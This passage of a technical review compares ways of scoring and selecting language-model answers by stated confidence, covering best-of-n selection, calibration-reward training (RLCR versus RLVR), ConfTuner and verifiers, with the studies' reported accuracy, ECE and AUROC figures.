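On BoolQ, using 25 times the computation did not improve accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy fell for four of the five models, from an average of 19.7% to 15.6%. GPT-OSS-120B's correct answers fell from about four out of 35 to one.

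With so few questions, most of these drops could be chance. The single attempts also seem to come from a prompt that asked only for the answer, so asking for a confidence may have changed some answers. Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that leading models had failed, which is why accuracy on yes-or-no questions can be so far below 50%. The result shows how selection by stated confidence can perform on questions chosen to fool models, but it is little evidence of how common such questions are in ordinary use. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compared one attempt with 25, and nobody seems to have measured accuracy between those points or on TruthfulQA as n grows. It is unknown whether accuracy on TruthfulQA first rises, as it does with over-optimized reward models.

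### Asking a different model

A separate checker helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that on 53% of the MATH problems that several models got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer. Some pairs of models agreed well above chance even when choosing among four letters in response to a random string of characters, so shared facts can't be the only cause of their agreement.

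Tan and colleagues report more encouraging results. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is compatible with the 53% figure, because that figure leaves out problems that the other models solved. They also trained small classifiers to detect self-consistent errors in Qwen2.5-7B's SciQ answers. A classifier that used Qwen's own internal activations had an AUROC of 0.825. One that used Llama-3.1-70B's activations on the same answers reached 0.874, and adding Qwen's activations raised this only to 0.879.

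## Training on correct answers, and training the confidence itself

After preference tuning, many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains the model on questions whose answers can be checked. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. RLVR uses no human preferences or reward model, so the bias towards high stated confidence that Leng and colleagues found can't distort the training. But the reward doesn't depend on confidence, so it doesn't discourage overconfident guesses. *Scaling with Confidence* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) and *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) both report that models trained this way often become poorly calibrated or overconfident.

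In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the effect and tried to fix it. They started from the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B, so preference tuning can't explain what they found. They trained it with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs in a third of the questions, and both in another third.

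On ordinary HotpotQA questions, RLVR raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. After training, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. Accuracy and ECE add up to 1.00, so the model must have given nearly every answer a confidence of about 100%. Best-of-n selection using these scores is no better than picking an answer at random. Stated confidence was only slightly better before training, with an AUROC of 0.54.

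Damani and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration. This holds on six question sets, where accuracy hardly changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA, however, the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because more answers were right.

### A reward for honest confidence

The remedy is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

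reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model writes a confidence of 1, it earns 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, which averages 0.20. If it writes 0.6, it earns 0.84 or −0.36, which averages 0.36. Writing 0.8 or 0.4 averages 0.32, and no other number beats 0.6. Under RLVR, the average reward would be 0.6 whatever the model wrote.

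A model that honestly states its chance p of being right gets an average reward of p², so it still maximizes its reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. This depends on the first term of the reward. With the squared error alone, an answer with an honest confidence of 60% gets −0.24 on average, while a nonsense answer with a confidence of 0 gets 0, the highest possible reward. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the squared error alone, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration became perfect.

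The reward also encourages a model to give its right answers to a question higher confidence than its wrong ones, if it can tell them apart. ECE does not measure this ranking. If half of a model's attempts at a question are right, writing 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated and gives a penalty of 0.25 per attempt. Writing 0.9 for the right attempts and 0.1 for the wrong ones reduces the penalty to 0.01.

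### Calibration and ranking after training

The table compares scores for the models trained on HotpotQA. Each cell gives the pooled AUROC, then the ECE. All the scores for the RLVR model are for the same answers.

| Score | HotpotQA | Six other question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Stated confidence after RLVR | 0.50 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.46 |
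| Probability of the RLVR model's answer tokens | 0.72 / 0.36 | 0.60 / 0.42 |
| Separate classifier, trained with log loss | 0.66 / 0.07 | 0.58 / 0.24 |
| Separate classifier, trained with squared error | 0.65 / 0.09 | 0.60 / 0.33 |
| Stated confidence after RLCR | 0.69 / 0.03 | 0.68 / 0.21 |

RLCR cut the ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 and raised the AUROC to 0.69, with an accuracy of 62.1%, about the same as after RLVR. The probability of the answer tokens had the highest AUROC on HotpotQA, but it is almost as overconfident as the RLVR model's stated confidence. Damani and colleagues explain that the model has usually settled on an answer while reasoning, so it writes that answer down with probability close to 1. The small differences that remain between these probabilities evidently still help separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so a developer who chose a score by its ECE would reject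 the one with the best AUROC.

The difference between 0.72 and 0.69 is within the margin of error, which is about 0.04 either way for each figure. The token probabilities also did well only on some kinds of question, with an AUROC of 0.79 on MATH-500 but 0.50 on TriviaQA and 0.42 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions.

On CommonsenseQA, the RLVR model had the better ECE, but its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. It got 90.8% of the questions right and stated near-certainty throughout, which gave it an ECE of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.50. The RLCR model was too cautious, which gave it an ECE of 0.30, but its AUROC was 0.73. On GSM8K, both models had an ECE of 0.20, with an AUROC of 0.50 after RLVR and 0.74 after RLCR.

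Training can also repair calibration while adding almost no ranking ability. Damani and colleagues took the finished RLVR model and trained only its analysis and confidence on the squared error, leaving the reasoning and answer alone. They adapted this method from earlier work, including *Rewarding Doubt* by Bani-Harouni and colleagues. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.08, but AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. Full RLCR training also gave smaller ranking gains on other models. For OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, ECE was 0.38 after RLVR and 0.09 after RLCR, while AUROC was 0.51 and 0.58, respectively. For Qwen3-8B, ECE was 0.36 and 0.23, and AUROC was 0.53 and 0.58.

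These AUROC values are pooled over questions, and the training data probably push the model towards judging questions instead of answers. The clearest clue to whether an answer is right is whether the relevant paragraphs are present, which is the same for all candidate answers to a question. The RLCR model's AUROC was 0.80 on test questions with paragraphs removed, as in training, but 0.69 on ordinary questions, where that clue is absent. The AUROC among candidates for a single question may well be lower still.

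### Self-scores against a separate classifier

The two classifiers in the table are separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B that Damani and colleagues fine-tuned to read the RLVR model's reasoning and answer and predict whether the answer was right. The classifiers learned from correctness labels, whereas a typical reward model learns from human preferences.

The classifiers were about as good as RLCR's stated confidence on HotpotQA but worse when the subject changed. On the six other question sets, their AUROC fell to 0.58 and 0.60, while RLCR's stayed at 0.68. The gap was widest on TriviaQA, where both classifiers scored 0.57 and RLCR scored 0.73. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model judging its own answers can use the same internal features that produced them. They also point out that its confidence had to keep adapting during training as its answers improved. The comparison isn't exact, because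 the classifiers scored the RLVR model's answers and the RLCR model scored its own.

The result was different for mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems from the Big-Math collection, both classifiers had an AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics tests, and RLCR had 0.67. RLCR also reached 0.78, but only when the model first learned from 500 analyses that DeepSeek-R1 had written of its solutions. On other subjects, the classifiers fell to 0.55 and 0.57, while this version of RLCR had 0.66. Its accuracy there was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the RLVR model, because it often found the right answer while reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8% but lowered its AUROC to 0.62.

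### Choosing among answers by trained confidence

Damani and colleagues also used the confidence scores to choose among answers. They sampled N answers per question from the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA and compared several ways of returning one:

- a plain majority vote;
- the answer with the highest stated confidence, which is best-of-n by self-score;
- a vote that weights each answer by its stated confidence;
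- the last two methods again, using the average likelihood of the response instead of its stated confidence.

In Damani and colleagues' tests, accuracy averaged over seven question sets rose with N for every method, and the confidence-weighted vote beat all the others. They plot the accuracy at each N but don't give the numbers. Within the range they tried, best-of-n by stated confidence did not show the drop in accuracy at larger N that occurs with reward models. Taubenfeld and colleagues also found that a weighted vote beat returning the top-scored answer, so the advantage of voting seems to remain after training for calibration.

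Good calibration doesn't guarantee that picking a model's more confident answers will improve accuracy, as the earlier example of easy and hard questions showed. Damani and colleagues argue that it does, and credit calibration for the gains. They also didn't run the same selection with the RLVR model's confidence or with the classifiers, so the experiment can't show how much RLCR's training contributed.

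Two other measurements suggest that RLCR's scores do differ between candidates. Damani and colleagues had the model attempt each question 16 times, and separately had it write 16 analyses of a single fixed answer. Confidence varied noticeably more across the attempts than across the analyses, so the variation is more than noise. They also added up the model's average confidence in each distinct answer to a question. The sum shouldn't exceed 1 when only one answer can be right. It was close to 1 on HotpotQA and above 1 on other question sets, though closer to 1 than the RLVR model's sum.

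### Training the confidence without reinforcement learning

Ordinary fine-tuning can also change stated confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have the model answer a question and then look at the probability it gives to each number from 0 to 100 as its confidence. The training loss is

loss = Σ (probability of writing i) × (c − i/100)²

where c is again 1 or 0. If a wrong answer comes with a 70% chance of writing 90 and a 30% chance of writing 20, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.58, and moving probability to lower numbers reduces it. Nobody has to decide in advance what the right confidence is.

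Training on HotpotQA cut the ECE on that set from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. Compared with the best rival method, calibration again improved more than ranking, with gains of up to 54.7% in ECE and up to 14.4% in AUROC.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes RLSR, a training method whose reward, like best-of-n, depends on confidence only through the rank of each response's score. RLSR matched or beat the rival methods with each of three confidence scores, but the tests were of selective prediction, where the system declines the questions it is least sure about. They don't show how RLSR would rank different answers to the same question.

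In April 2026, after publishing an analysis plan, Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state a useful confidence. The training data came from 2,000 TriviaQA questions that the model had answered ten times each. The number of right answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The plan was to keep only the questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers.

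The AUROC of stated confidence on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Cacioli attributes both drops to the filter, which left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high targets, so the model could fit them by always writing a high number.

Cacioli repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not in the original plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. The trained model almost always stated a confidence of 5 or 95, about equally often. Answers with a 95 were right 77.1% of the time, and answers with a 5 were right 22.3%. These results give a = 0.78 and b = 0.23 in the earlier two-level notation, which would be excellent if they held among candidates for the same question.

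Training the confidence itself probably doesn't help the model choose among its answers to a question. The targets describe questions, and on most of them the model's ten answers were all right or all wrong. The model is likely to have learned which questions it can answer, as Kadavath and colleagues' model did when trained to predict P(IK). On questions of medium difficulty, where the model got four to seven of ten attempts right, the ranking got worse after training, though there were few such questions.

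The training also lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 7.5 points, more than a perfect choice among ten of the original model's answers would have added. Accuracy on MMLU, which was not used in the training, rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, and Cacioli could not establish why. The training evidently changed how the model answers as well as how it scores its answers.

### Stated confidence in reasoning models

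Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and developers train them heavily with rewards for correct answers. The models' stated confidence is more informative than the RLVR results suggest. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (March 2026), Del, Kängsepp and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They used 17 tasks covering mathematics, science and related subjects, and the humanities. They sampled ten answers to each question and drew subsets of one, two, five or eight.

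The majority answer in each subset counted as the model's answer. Each majority answer received three scores: the average confidence stated in the responses that gave it, the share of responses that agreed with it, and the average of the two. The table shows the pooled AUROC of each score for separating right majority answers from wrong ones.

| Score and number of answers | Mathematics | Science and related | Humanities |
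|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of both, 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Average of both, 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Choosing between two answers with the combined score did better than choosing among eight with either score alone. The results barely depended on how much weight each score had. Combining the scores helped most when there were few samples, which was also when the two scores agreed least. Taubenfeld and colleagues' weighted vote combines the same two kinds of information.

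These figures measure whether a system can identify when its answer is reliable. The system always gave the majority answer, so the three scores never affected its choice. Voting alone raised accuracy from 89.6% with one answer to 91.9% with eight in mathematics, and from 79.1% to 81.0% in science and related subjects.

One likely reason for the gap between these models and the RLVR model is the length of the reasoning. The RLVR model wrote an average of 92 tokens per HotpotQA question. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied the length directly on 270 questions, using a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. When the model stopped reasoning before using its allotted tokens, the program added the word "Wait" and made it continue.

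On factual questions, increasing the tokens per answer from about 15 to about 220 raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.66 to 0.84. Accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%, so better answers can't explain the improvement. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no direct access to its own uncertainty and has to bring out alternatives by writing. That seems too strong, given how much information about errors Orgad and colleagues found in models' internal activations. But it may be true of what a model can put into words, and it suggests that asking for confidence after a very short answer is the least favorable way to use stated confidence.

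Podolak and Verma also gave the model's reasoning to a different model, GPT-4o-mini, and asked it to predict the final answer. GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for the original model's own stated confidence. When the reasoning is long, an outside scorer may therefore be able to get from it nearly all the information reflected in the self-score.

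### The same candidates, ranked by the model and by a verifier

The fairest way to compare a self-score with an external scorer is to have both choose from the same candidates. No published experiment seems to compare stated confidence or P(True) with a reward model trained on human preferences in this way. The closest results use the likelihood a model assigns to its own text and scorers trained to recognize correct answers.

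Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained Qwen3-0.6B on correct answers until it stopped improving, then sampled 32 answers per question. The verifier was a copy of this model, trained further on the original model's right and wrong attempts. It scores the reasoning by how probable it is given the question and the answer. The test sets were GSM8K and Countdown, in which the model must combine four given numbers to reach a target. The table gives the percentage of right choices on questions with both right and wrong candidates.

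| Way of choosing among 32 | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1 | 63.8 |
| The model's own log-probability | 75.7 | 63.1 |
| Majority vote | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| Shortest reasoning | 86.9 | 69.9 |
| Trained verifier | 96.9 | 76.5 |

On Countdown, choosing answers by the model's own likelihood worked far better than choosing at random, but scored 21 points below the verifier. On GSM8K, it was no better than random. The verifier's large lead on Countdown has limited practical value, because a few lines of code can check whether an answer reaches the target. On GSM8K, the verifier beat a majority vote by about one point on 472 questions, which could be chance.

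The verifier did better than the vote when most candidates were wrong, and worse otherwise. On the 141 GSM8K questions where most candidates were wrong, the verifier chose a right answer 38.3% of the time, compared with 19.3% for the vote and 21.7% for a random pick. On the other 331, the vote was right 99.7% of the time and the verifier 92.7%.

*Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) reports that a model's own uncertainty and a reward model's scores work well together. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 32 answers per question, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model for mathematics estimated the probability that each was right. The most accurate method on most of the test sets first discarded the answers whose closing text had the highest entropy, where Qwen was least certain of its next tokens. It then took a vote among the rest,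 weighted by the reward model's scores. Without the reward model, discarding the uncertain answers and taking an unweighted vote generally beat voting over all 32.
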